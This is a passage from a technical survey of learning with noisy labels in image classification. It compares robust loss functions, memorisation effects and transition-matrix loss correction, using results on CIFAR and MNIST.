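| 2019, CIFAR-100, symmetric flips | 50.8% | – | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| 2019, CIFAR-100, two classes per group | 61.9% | – | 61.7% | 63.1% |

The two papers trained differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Generalised cross-entropy beats cross-entropy in every symmetric test and loses to it in three of the four others. The share of wrong labels doesn't explain this. In the 2018 test, 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong in both of the following cases. Generalised cross-entropy beat cross-entropy by 2.8 points when the flips were symmetric, but lost by 3.4 points when the wrong labels fell on similar classes. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that networks become confident in wrong labels when the classes are alike. The loss then no longer discounts those labels, because their p is high.

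Under pair flips, knowing the matrix helped far more than changing the loss. In the test in the fourth row, forward correction with the true T reached 70.8%, against 47.2% for generalised cross-entropy. Under symmetric flips, forward correction reached 54.7%, seven points less than generalised cross-entropy.

Symmetric cross-entropy did better than cross-entropy in all four of its tests, but its settings changed from test to test. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used 0.1 times cross-entropy plus 4·(1−p). On CIFAR-100 they used 6 times cross-entropy plus 0.4·(1−p), which is nearly ordinary cross-entropy. They chose other weights for 40% flips between similar classes, though someone with a mislabelled dataset doesn't know which kind of flips it contains.

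### The unhinged loss

Mean absolute error is not convex in the network's scores. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) asked whether, with two classes, a convex loss can have a constant sum, meaning that the losses for the two labels add up to the same constant C at every score. Each label's loss is then C minus the other's, so both can be convex only if both are straight lines. Apart from scale and shift, the only possibility is the unhinged loss, which is 1−v for a positive label and 1+v for a negative one, where v is the classifier's score.

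The unhinged loss can fall below zero without limit, so it lies outside Long and Servedio's proof that flips defeat convex losses, and the learner has to cap the length of the weight vector. For a linear classifier, the best weights then point in the direction of the average input, computed after reversing the signs of the negative examples. Flips multiply the length of that average by 1−2ε but don't change its direction, so the classifier stays the same. van Rooyen and colleagues tested this on a version of Long and Servedio's dataset, with 800 training examples and 40% of labels flipped. The unhinged loss made no errors, while the hinge loss used in support vector machines had an average error of 42%. They also proved that the hinge loss gives the same solution under very strong regularisation, which is a heavy penalty on large weights.

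Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, object that a classifier can be unaffected by label flips and still be bad. In their example every label is positive. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 0.999) and half at (0.05, −0.1). The rule "positive if the first coordinate is positive" classifies every point correctly. The unhinged classifier here scores each point by its dot product with the average input, about (0.29, 0.20). The third point scores −0.006, so the classifier gets half the data wrong even with clean labels. Flips leave its error rate at 50%, so the theorem still holds.

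The failure occurs because the unhinged loss is linear. Raising the score of an example that is already classified correctly lowers the loss as much as raising the score of a misclassified one, so the distant second point outweighs the third. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss gives reasonable accuracy on natural data. The constant-sum condition preserves the ranking of classifiers under the chosen loss, but their example shows that this ranking may differ from the ranking by number of mistakes.

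### Recent loss design

Two lines of work followed these losses. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the first, which adds two symmetric losses so that the network fits the data faster. The second drops the constant-sum requirement. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) defines a loss as "asymmetric" if, whenever one label is more common than any other at an input, the average loss is lowest when the network is certain of that label. Such losses tolerate pair flips below 50% if each input has exactly one correct class, which Hu and Ma assume. These losses don't remove the shift at ambiguous inputs.

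Memorisation also remains a problem, because mean absolute error, like cross-entropy, is lowest on the training set when the network gives every recorded label a probability of 1. Hu and Ma trained networks on CIFAR-100 with generalised cross-entropy and with a combination that includes an asymmetric loss, and under several kinds of noise accuracy rose quickly at first, then stalled or fell.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, turn any loss into a symmetric one by subtracting its average over all K labels. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives

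−z_y + (z_1 + … + z_K)/K

where z_k is the score of class k and y the recorded label. They prove that this is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike, apart from scale and shift, so it extends the unhinged loss to many classes. Because it has no lower limit, they rescale the scores to a fixed length. They also propose two blends with mean absolute error. One, SGCE, applies the same subtraction to generalised cross-entropy. The other, α-MAE, mixes the unhinged loss and mean absolute error directly.

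Their tests on CIFAR-100 include asymmetric flips within groups of similar classes, following Patrini and colleagues. The table gives test accuracy at 40% flips for two schedules of the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. One lowers the rate gradually, and the other keeps it constant until 95% of training is over and then divides it by ten.

| Loss | Symmetric, gradual | Asymmetric, gradual | Symmetric, late drop | Asymmetric, late drop |
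|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.8% | 45.5% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 56.4% | 40.2% | 64.1% | 49.0% |
| Unhinged | 59.9% | 42.6% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| SGCE | 63.5% | 41.1% | 66.7% | 50.9% |
| α-MAE | 65.9% | 42.0% | 64.4% | 65.0% |

With the gradual schedule, the new losses beat cross-entropy by 12 to 18 points under symmetric flips. Under asymmetric flips, none of the nine alternatives that Lemire Paquin and colleagues tried beat cross-entropy. The late drop raised accuracy under the same flips by 22 points with the unhinged loss and 23 with α-MAE, but by less than four with cross-entropy. This is probably because a long period of small steps gives the network time to memorise individual labels.

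The comparison also disadvantages asymmetric flips, because Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned every loss on 80% symmetric flips and reused those settings throughout. Even so, the same two losses reach 65% accuracy under 40% asymmetric flips without any estimate of T, only about seven points below the 71.6% to 72.5% they reach on clean labels. That fits the theory for images that are mostly unambiguous.

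## Experiments on the damage to an ordinary network

To measure the damage that wrong labels do to ordinary training, researchers usually corrupt the training labels according to a chosen matrix, train a network with cross-entropy and the usual settings, and test it on clean labels. The result depends heavily on when they test. Han and colleagues report the average test accuracy over the last ten of 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Others also give the highest accuracy from any epoch. These figures can differ by more than 20 percentage points, because a network trained on wrong labels usually improves for a while and then gets worse.

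### Memorisation

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters learned all 50,000 labels, with the same training settings and only a small multiple of the usual training time. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks again learned all of them, and the test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased.

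*Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) converts a corruption level α with c classes to a flip rate of α(c−1)/c, because a random label can match the true class. Full corruption of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, is therefore a flip rate of 90%, the limit for symmetric flipping.

Memorisation comes late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest. This may be because networks first learn patterns that many images share. In a second experiment, they trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded which of 1,000 examples it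 got wrong. With real images, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, so it was probably picking up shared patterns. With random pixels, error rates differed between examples by about as much as chance would produce.

A wrong label fits no shared pattern, so the network has to learn it as an exception. To fit a cat labelled "dog" among correctly labelled cats, it needs a small region around that image where it predicts "dog". Arpit and colleagues found signs of such regions by counting the validation images whose predicted class changes within a distance of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The count rose sharply as the network went from learning the general pattern to fitting the noise.

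Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, slow memorisation but do not prevent it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with both, and it still fitted about 90% of its random labels. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout could hold back the fitting of random labels on CIFAR-10 while barely reducing accuracy on real ones. A smaller network is not clearly safer. On partly corrupted MNIST, the best validation accuracy required a larger network than on the clean data, perhaps because the spare parameters absorb the noise without disturbing the rest. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, Arpit and colleagues saw no relation between network size and accuracy.

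Studies disagree about where in a network memorisation happens. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites evidence that it happens in the last layers, evidence that the neurons responsible are scattered throughout the network, and evidence that the final classifier plays no part. This matters for repair because retraining the last layers would help only if the wrong labels had left the earlier ones intact.

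### A network that fits all its labels

*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple model of how bad the late phase can get. In this model, a network flexible enough to fit every training label classifies a new image of class i as class j with probability T_ij, which is also the probability that a training image of class i is labelled j.

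A nearest-neighbour classifier, which Arpit and colleagues cite as the typical memorising algorithm, stores the training set and gives each new image the label of the most similar stored one. Suppose a new cat picture most resembles a stored cat picture. With 40% pair flips, the stored picture has a 60% chance of being labelled "cat" and a 40% chance of being labelled "dog", and the new picture gets the same label.

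Accuracy on clean test labels is then the average diagonal entry of T, which is 1−ε for both symmetric and pair flipping. On unambiguous images with a flip rate of 40%, a learner that always picks the most common label, as in the theory for unlimited data, makes no mistakes, whereas one that copies individual labels is wrong 40% of the time. Training tends to move a network from picking the most common label toward copying individual labels.

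Chen and colleagues tested the model by flipping labels in CIFAR-10, training a 110-layer network on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other. With 70% symmetric flips, and with 40% flips to a single other class, the network's table of predictions by true class was close to T. For both kinds of flip, the network correctly classified about 1−ε of the held-out images whose labels were still correct. Some results were slightly lower, as expected, since the network would also make mistakes after training on clean labels.

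Contrary to the model's assumptions, the network did not fully fit its labels at high rates of symmetric flipping. With 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of labels flipped, it reached training accuracies of only 58%, 40%, 24% and 36%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, the random shifting and mirroring of training images, which shows the network a slightly different picture each time. A network that had learned only the general pattern could have matched no more than about 30%, 20%, 10% and 11% of the labels, so the network memorised some labels in each case. Its predictions on new images still followed T closely, and Chen and colleagues leave the reason open.

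### When the test labels are noisy too

Someone with a mislabelled dataset usually has no clean test set and can only check predictions against held-out noisy labels. Under the model, the prediction for an image of class i and its noisy label are two independent draws from row i of T. Both are j with probability T_ij², so the probability that they agree is the sum of T_ij² over j:

- symmetric flipping: (1−ε)² + ε²/(K−1)
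- pair flipping: (1−ε)² + ε²

For ten classes, this gives:

| Flip rate | Accuracy on clean labels, both kinds | Agreement with noisy labels, symmetric | Agreement with noisy labels, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 68% |
| 40% | 60% | 38% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 11% | 68% |
| 100% | 0% | 11% | 100% |

Pair flipping looks milder than symmetric flipping at every rate when networks are tested against noisy labels, because the network trained on pair-flipped labels agrees with them more often. The two networks are equally accurate on the true labels. At 100% pair flipping, the network agrees with every noisy label and is always wrong. Chen and colleagues estimate an unknown flip rate from the agreement by inverting the formula for symmetric flipping. If the labels are actually pair-flipped at 45%, the agreement is 50.5% and the estimated rate is about 30%.

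Ghiassi and colleagues extended the formula to other matrices, including ones that flip only some of the classes, and tested three patterns on CIFAR-10 at flip rates from 0 to 100%. The largest gap between formula and experiment was 8.7 points for one pattern and about 3 and 4 points for the other two. They note that papers disagree about which kind of noise does more harm. They also find that accuracy under asymmetric flips stops falling at high rates and then recovers, and conclude that such noise is easier to counter at those rates. However, they measure accuracy against the given labels, so the recovery is the same effect as in the last two rows of the table, and recovering the true classes still requires knowing the matrix.

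### The uncorrected networks in *Co-teaching*

Han and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network without correcting for the flipped labels, as a baseline for their method. The table lists the network's final accuracy on clean test labels next to 1−ε.

| Flips | 1−ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 80% | 94.1% | 76.3% | 47.6% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 50% | 66.1% | 48.9% | 25.2% |
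| Pair, 45% | 55% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 32.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the results are a little below 1−ε, as expected for a network that memorises its labels and would make some mistakes even without noise. CIFAR-100 is harder, so a network that fits noisy labels there makes more ordinary errors on top of those caused by the wrong labels. Dividing each CIFAR-100 result by 1−ε gives an implied accuracy of 50% to 59% on clean labels.

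On MNIST, the network's accuracy exceeds the model's 1−ε by 14 and 16 points under symmetric flips, but by only 1.5 under pair flips. This could happen if the network behaved more like a vote among the three nearest training images, with ties settled at random, than like a copy of the nearest one. Two wrong labels usually differ under symmetric flips, so they rarely outvote a correct one, but under pair flips they always match. The vote would be right 92% of the time at 20% symmetric, 61% at 50% symmetric and 57% at 45% pair, which is close to the measured 94%, 66% and 57%. Nobody has shown that the network works this way, but any partial averaging over similar images would help more against symmetric flips than against pair flips.

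These figures give little support to Han and colleagues' remark that the pair case is "much harder" than the symmetric one, at least for a network without any correction. Pair flipping is worse on MNIST, about equal on CIFAR-10 and milder on CIFAR-100. Its lower rate should give it an advantage of up to five points, but it has an advantage only on CIFAR-100.

### Equal flip rates

*Robust Feature Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2023) allows a comparison at the same rates. It reports the peak and final test accuracy of an 18-layer network trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy. The last column is 1−ε times the network's final accuracy on clean data, 93.1%.

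| Flip rate | Symmetric, peak | Symmetric, final | Pair, peak | Pair, final | Full memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | 88.3% | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 83.8% | 70.2% | 65.2% |
| 40% | 78.7% | 62.6% | 78.3% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 39.8% | – | – | 37.2% |
| 80% | 38.4% | 16.9% | – | – | 18.6% |

At a 20% flip rate, pair flips do less damage than symmetric flips, by three points of peak accuracy and less than one point of final accuracy. At 40%, pair flips do more damage, with almost equal peak accuracy but final accuracy nearly six points lower. Pair flips then bring final accuracy almost down to the level of full memorisation, while symmetric flips leave it seven points above that level.

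The near-equal peaks are surprising because the diagonal margin at 40% is 0.56 for symmetric flips and 0.20 for pair flips. Under the worst-case theory, symmetric flips require about 3 times as much data and pair flips about 25 times, and a difference of that size should be visible. One plausible reason it isn't is that cross-entropy trains a network on the whole mix of labels, and pair-flipped labels hold more information about the true class than symmetric ones at the same flip rate.

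Other experiments at 40% had similar results. When Zhang and Sabuncu and Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, flips to one particular class lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 5.5 points more than symmetric flips did.

The uncorrected rows of Patrini and colleagues show the order at lower rates. "Structured" here means their flips between chosen similar classes.

| Dataset and network | No flips | Symmetric, 20% | Structured, 20% | Structured, 60% |
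|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 97.9% | 96.9% | 97.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 87.8% | 83.7% | 85.0% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 90.1% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 68.5% | 57.9% | 63.5% | 17.1% |

Symmetric flips at 20% do more damage than structured flips in every row, but only the CIFAR-100 row is a fair comparison. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the structured flips affect only five of the ten classes, so they change about half as many labels as symmetric flips at the same setting. On CIFAR-100 they affect every class, so both kinds of flip change the same share of labels, and the structured flips lower accuracy by 5.6 points less than the symmetric ones. Patrini and colleagues ran each CIFAR experiment only once, so the small CIFAR-10 differences are unreliable, but the CIFAR-100 gap is probably too large to be chance.

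*A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) calls Patrini and colleagues' pattern of label flips for CIFAR-10 "more challenging" than uniform flips.

For an ordinary network, pair flipping is about as harmful as symmetric flipping, or milder, at rates up to roughly 20%. It is somewhat worse at 40%, mainly at the end of training, and much worse near 50% and beyond. With 60% symmetric flips, peak accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 68%, because the true class remains the most common label. With 60% structured flips, accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 17%, below the 27% that full memorisation would give, because averaging over similar images now favours the wrong class.

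### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy doesn't show which wrong classes a network predicts. With ten classes and 40% flips, a network that fits its labels is right 60% of the time under either kind of flipping. Under symmetric flipping, it labels about 4% of cats as dogs and about 4% as each of the other eight wrong classes. Under pair flipping from cat to dog, it labels 40% of cats as dogs and makes no other errors on cats. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants a rough sorting of images, but it is decisive for an attacker who wants one kind of input to pass as another.

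Label flipping can also damage accuracy on some classes and spare others. In Patrini and colleagues' MNIST test at 60% flipping, overall accuracy was 53.0%, and the five classes with clean labels made up about half the test set. If the network kept its usual 98% accuracy on those five, it got only about 8% of the other five right. The same calculation for the 32-layer CIFAR-10 network gives about 17% on the flipped classes. Full memorisation of the training labels would have left accuracy on the flipped classes at around 40% for MNIST and 36% for CIFAR-10. Both estimates are lower, as one would expect if the networks had learned the majority label in each flipped class, which at 60% is the wrong one.

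Symmetric flips treat all classes alike but harm some more than others, as the gap between the best and worst classes in Wang and colleagues' cross-entropy test showed. The model of a network that copies its labels can't account for this gap because it leaves out how hard each class is to learn.

### Pretrained models

All of these networks started from random weights. Practitioners now often start from a model already trained on a large collection of other data, so flipped labels can damage an ability the model already had. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify images with no further training by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Prompt tuning keeps the model fixed and learns only a few vectors that replace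 the words around the class name.

Li and colleagues tested symmetric flips at 40%, 60% and 80% and pair flips at 20%, 30% and 40% on image sets including cars, flowers, textures and satellite photographs. As the flip rate rose, the accuracy of ordinary prompt tuning fell below that of the untuned model.

Li and colleagues trace this to the size of the updates, which under cross-entropy are largest for the labels that the model finds least probable. An untrained network gives every label about the same probability, so at first a wrong label has no more influence than a right one. CLIP is already confident, so a car labelled "car" produces almost no update, while a car labelled "dog" produces one close to the maximum. Wrong labels therefore dominate training from the first step, and they do so more when the model was better to begin with. They also cite earlier work that found prompt tuning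 more resistant to noise than other ways of adapting such models.

Training only a linear classifier on a pretrained model's features is much safer. *LiLAW* (2025), a method that adjusts the weight of each training example, reports its accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 and its gain over ordinary training. Subtracting the gains gives the ordinary linear classifier's accuracy under symmetric flips: about 81% with no flips, 78% at 20%, 74% at 50% and 68% at 70%. A network with the same clean accuracy that fitted all its labels would score about 40% at a flip rate of 50%. *LiLAW* also warns that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters overfits severely to noise. A linear classifier is probably safer because it has too few parameters to fit each wrong label individually. That protects it from memorisation but not from pair flips that move the boundary between classes, which harm a learner of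 any size.

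## Experiments on loss correction

In theory, both forward and backward correction recover the classifier that clean labels would give, provided the matrix is right and the data are unlimited. Experimenters who flip the labels themselves know the true matrix, so they can measure how much of any shortfall comes from using a wrong one.

### Early tests with true and estimated matrices

Patrini and colleagues trained each network with ordinary cross-entropy, with each correction using the true T, and with each correction using T estimated from anchor points. They flipped labels between similar digits on MNIST, between similar classes on CIFAR-10, and to the next class within each group of five on CIFAR-100. Their hardest setting flipped 60% of the labels in the affected classes. The table gives test accuracy.

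| Dataset and network | Clean labels, no correction | No correction | Forward, true T | Forward, estimate | Backward, true T | Backward, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% | 93.0% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 87.8% | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 90.1% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% | 36.8% | 18.5% |

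With the true matrix, forward correction came within about three points of training on clean labels in every row. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong, it scored 68.4%. With the estimated matrix it scored 15.9%, slightly worse than no correction.

At a 20% flip rate on CIFAR-100, forward correction with the true matrix raised accuracy from 63.5% to 68.1% under structured flips, which go to a single class, and from 57.9% to 64.0% under symmetric flips. With the matrix known, structured flips lowered accuracy very little, while symmetric flips still lowered it by more than four points. This fits the earlier calculation that concentrated flips leave more information in the labels.

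Backward correction did much worse on the deeper networks. With the true matrix and 20% structured flips, it scored 53.8% on CIFAR-100, ten points lower than without correction. With the estimated matrix it scored 63.8%, probably because the estimate understated the flips and so changed the loss less. A small network was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 40% of one class and 5% of the other mislabelled. It scored 82.1% with backward correction, 80.9% with forward correction and 58.1% without correction. Large networks can more easily reduce the backward loss through its negative weights, which may explain the difference.

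### How an estimate can point to the wrong class

Patrini and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to heavy noise combined with only 500 images per class. The flip rate may be a simpler explanation, although they do not test it. In one group, 60% of beavers are labeled "dolphin", but only 40% of dolphins are. The image most likely to be labeled "dolphin" is therefore a beaver. The anchor-point procedure uses that image as its typical dolphin and copies its label probabilities, 40% "beaver" and 60% "dolphin", into the dolphin row. The corrected network then fits the noisy labels best by classifying every beaver as a dolphin. As with any pair flips above 50%, this mistake can't be detected from the noisy labels.

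The same reasoning roughly predicts the results on the other datasets. On MNIST, the flips send 2 to 7, 3 to 8 and 7 to 1, and swap 5 with 6. Mislabelled images outnumber correctly labelled ones only among those labelled 5, 6 or 7, so a network using the estimated matrix should misclassify those three digits. The matrix's rows for 2 and 7 would both be estimated from images of 2s, so the network couldn't tell whether to label a 2 as 2 or 7. Accuracy should fall to between 60% and 70%, and forward correction scored 64.9%. On CIFAR-10, only cats and dogs should be swapped, and using the estimate lowered accuracy by about ten points.

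Pair flipping at a 45% rate leaves the correct label only ten points ahead of the wrong one. Han and colleagues tested forward correction in this setting, using a network trained on the noisy labels to estimate the noise transition matrix. Each cell gives the test accuracy without correction and then with it.

| Dataset | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Pair, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.1% → 98.8% | 66.1% → 79.6% | 56.5% → 0.24% |
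| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% → 84.6% | 48.9% → 59.8% | 49.5% → 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.6% → 61.9% | 25.2% → 41.0% | 32.0% → 1.6% |

Under 20% symmetric flips, forward correction beat every other method in the comparison, including co-teaching, on all three datasets. Under pair flips its accuracy collapsed, which Han and colleagues attribute to the method's heavy reliance on a correct estimate of the noise transition matrix.

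An accuracy of 0.24% is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the MNIST network must have learned to separate the classes but given them the wrong names. A matrix whose rows are shifted by one place would produce this. Suppose the estimator mistakes a cat for a typical dog, so the dog row becomes 55% "cat" and 45% "dog". Cat pictures carry labels in those proportions, so the network learns to call them dogs. If every row has the same error, every prediction is off by one class in the same direction. Swapping the two numbers within each row would do much less harm. The cat row would then be 45% "cat" and 55% "dog", but "cat" would still be the only class that could produce both labels.

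This explanation is an inference from the scores. Misread anchor points could be the cause, but so could a transposed matrix, which would also shift every prediction under pair flips and do no harm under symmetric ones. The five MNIST runs differed by only about 0.03 points, which suggests a systematic error more than five unlucky estimates. The 1.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is too close to the 1% expected from guessing to support either explanation.

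### Estimates that beat the true matrix

Forward correction can work better with an estimated matrix than with the true one, so poor estimation is not its only problem. Bae and colleagues compared several matrices under one training setup, with five runs each. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric flips, the uncorrected network reached 46.6% accuracy, forward correction with the true matrix 57.4%, and forward correction with the Dual-T estimate 71.8%. A matrix that overstates the flip rate reduces the influence of each recorded label, which may slow memorisation, but Bae and colleagues do not test that explanation.

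Results also depended on how the matrix was used in training. With the true matrix in the same setting, their method of sampling examples in proportion to the reweighting ratios reached 66.8%, about nine points higher than forward correction.

For CIFAR-100 with 40% flips between chosen classes, however, forward correction was most accurate with the true matrix, at 31.9%. With the five estimated matrices, its accuracy ranged from 14.0% to 31.3%. The uncorrected network reached 27.3%, so the choice of matrix could make forward correction less accurate than no correction.

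### Long training with the true matrix

Feng and colleagues designed their 2026 study to rule out estimation error. They gave forward correction the true transition matrix, left out the techniques that usually accompany it, and trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs. Accuracy peaked early, at a higher level than without correction, but then fell, and by the end of training the corrected network was no better than the uncorrected one.

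Their proof about memorisation explains the end state. The forward loss is −log of an average of the entries in the recorded label's column of T, weighted by the predicted probabilities. A network that fits each image separately therefore becomes certain of the class with the largest entry in that column. It uses T as a lookup table from labels to classes, regardless of the image, and its accuracy on class i is the sum of T_ij over the labels j that the table assigns to class i.

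For symmetric flips below (K−1)/K, each label maps to itself, and accuracy falls to about 1−ε, as it does without correction.

Feng and colleagues work out only the symmetric case, but the proof also covers pair flips. As in the symmetric case, each label maps to itself when the flip rate is below 50%, so at a 45% flip rate both the corrected and the uncorrected network end at 55% on unambiguous images. Correction with the known flip matrix moves the class boundaries back to the right place early in training, but the benefit disappears once the network has memorised every label. Above 50%, the mapping moves each label back one class. At a 60% flip rate, a network that reached the minimum of the corrected loss would be right 60% of the time, compared with 40% without correction.

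A network trained with a corrected loss may not reach the minimum of that loss. When it assigns almost all the probability to any one class, the gradient of the loss with respect to its scores nearly vanishes. Feng and colleagues argue that a network that first assigns almost all the probability to the recorded label can therefore keep that prediction, even when a different one would give a lower loss.

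Other matrices can produce stranger tables. Feng and colleagues give an example with three classes:

| True class | label "bird" | label "dog" | label "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The correct label is the most common one in every row, but the largest entry in the "dog" column belongs to birds and the largest in the "cat" column belongs to dogs. A memorising network with forward correction never predicts "cat". It gets 95% of birds, 35% of dogs and no cats right. Its average accuracy is 43%, close to the 41% it would reach without correction, so that figure alone would not show that the network misclassifies every cat.

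The high scores in the 2017 tests are consistent with the proof. On CIFAR-100 at a 60% flip rate, full memorisation with the true matrix would have given at most about 60% of the clean accuracy, or 41%. The network scored 68.4%, so it had memorised little. Patrini and colleagues trained a narrow 44-layer network for 150 epochs. It had roughly 0.7 million parameters, compared with about 11 million in Feng and colleagues' network.

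### A floor under the training loss

If memorisation causes the decline, then preventing it should help even when the matrix is correct. Toner and Storkey tested this with their floor under the training loss, meant to keep a network from fitting individual flips. The table gives test accuracy at a 40% flip rate. In the last column, labels flip only within CIFAR-100's groups of five related classes.

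| Training | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.9% | 35.3% | 42.4% |
| Cross-entropy with floor | 76.0% | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Forward correction | 75.1% | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| Forward correction with floor | 82.2% | 50.2% | 43.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the floor alone helped about as much as forward correction with the true matrix, and adding it to forward correction gained another seven points.

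In the last column the correction used the wrong matrix, because Toner and Storkey always corrected for symmetric flips. Forward correction then did slightly worse than no correction. The floor was also calculated for symmetric flips, so it was too high for concentrated ones. With 100 classes and 40% symmetric flips, a network that memorises nothing has an average cross-entropy of at least about 2.5. If the flips are spread over only four classes, it can reach about 1.2. A floor of 2.5 stops ordinary training while there is still much to learn, which probably explains the drop from 42.4% to 34.7%.

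### Information lost with each label

Feng and colleagues give a second, more general reason for the overfitting. Suppose there are several hypotheses about the clean class probabilities at some input. A noisy label drawn there depends on the hypothesis only through the clean label, so it can't carry more information than the clean label about which hypothesis is true. They prove that it carries less unless the matrix leaves the labels unchanged or only renames the classes, as pair flipping at 100% does.

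The theorem does not determine how much is lost, and the loss alone can't explain the collapse, since simpler models learn well from the same labels. But the theorem does suggest testing the effect of collecting more labels per image. Feng and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image from one to ten noisy labels and compared forward correction, using the true matrix, with an ideal selection method that finds every clean label. Forward correction's accuracy rose steadily with the number of labels and approached that of ideal selection. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

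With pair flips at 45%, repeated labels help someone who knows the matrix. A cat picture with ten independent labels will usually have some that read "cat" and some that read "dog". Only cat pictures can get both labels, so the picture must show a cat. Someone using the matrix is wrong only if all ten labels are "dog", which happens about three times in 10,000. A majority vote among the ten labels, without the matrix, is right only about 62% of the time. Most datasets provide only one label per image, and then both approaches are right 55% of the time.

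### Pretrained features and mixed examples

Feng and colleagues also tried to keep the network near its early peak. They first trained it on the images without labels, so that its features could not fit the flipped labels. They then added mixup, which trains on weighted blends of two images and their labels. One version, FEC, keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only a linear classifier with forward correction. The other, JEC, trains the features and the classifier together. The table compares both with DivideMix, which picks out the examples that are probably clean and discards the labels of the rest.

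| Dataset and flips | Cross-entropy | Forward alone | FEC | JEC | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 79.4% | 79.8% | 87.3% | 88.8% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 85.6% | 78.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 80.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
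| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 62.0% | 61.5% | 60.5% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 52.7% | 50.1% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 44.1% | 16.2% | 31.5% |

The stated rates must include random labels that happen to match the true class, since 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be impossible if 90% of labels were actually wrong. The actual flip rate in that row is about 81%.

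FEC loses little accuracy as the noise grows, as expected of a linear classifier on fixed features. The fixed features also limit its accuracy, and under asymmetric flips it does worse than plain cross-entropy. JEC is better than FEC at low flip rates and nearly matches DivideMix under asymmetric flips, but its accuracy collapses on CIFAR-100 at 90%. Feng and colleagues call their two versions fully competitive with methods that select clean examples, but DivideMix beats both in seven of the nine rows. FEC beats DivideMix in the other two, at the highest symmetric rate, by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.6 on CIFAR-100.

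Loss correction accounts for only part of these gains. Mixup without correction or pretraining reached 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20% symmetric flips, the same as JEC. At 50% it reached 87.1%, less than two points behind JEC, but at 80% and 90% it fell behind by 7 and 16 points.

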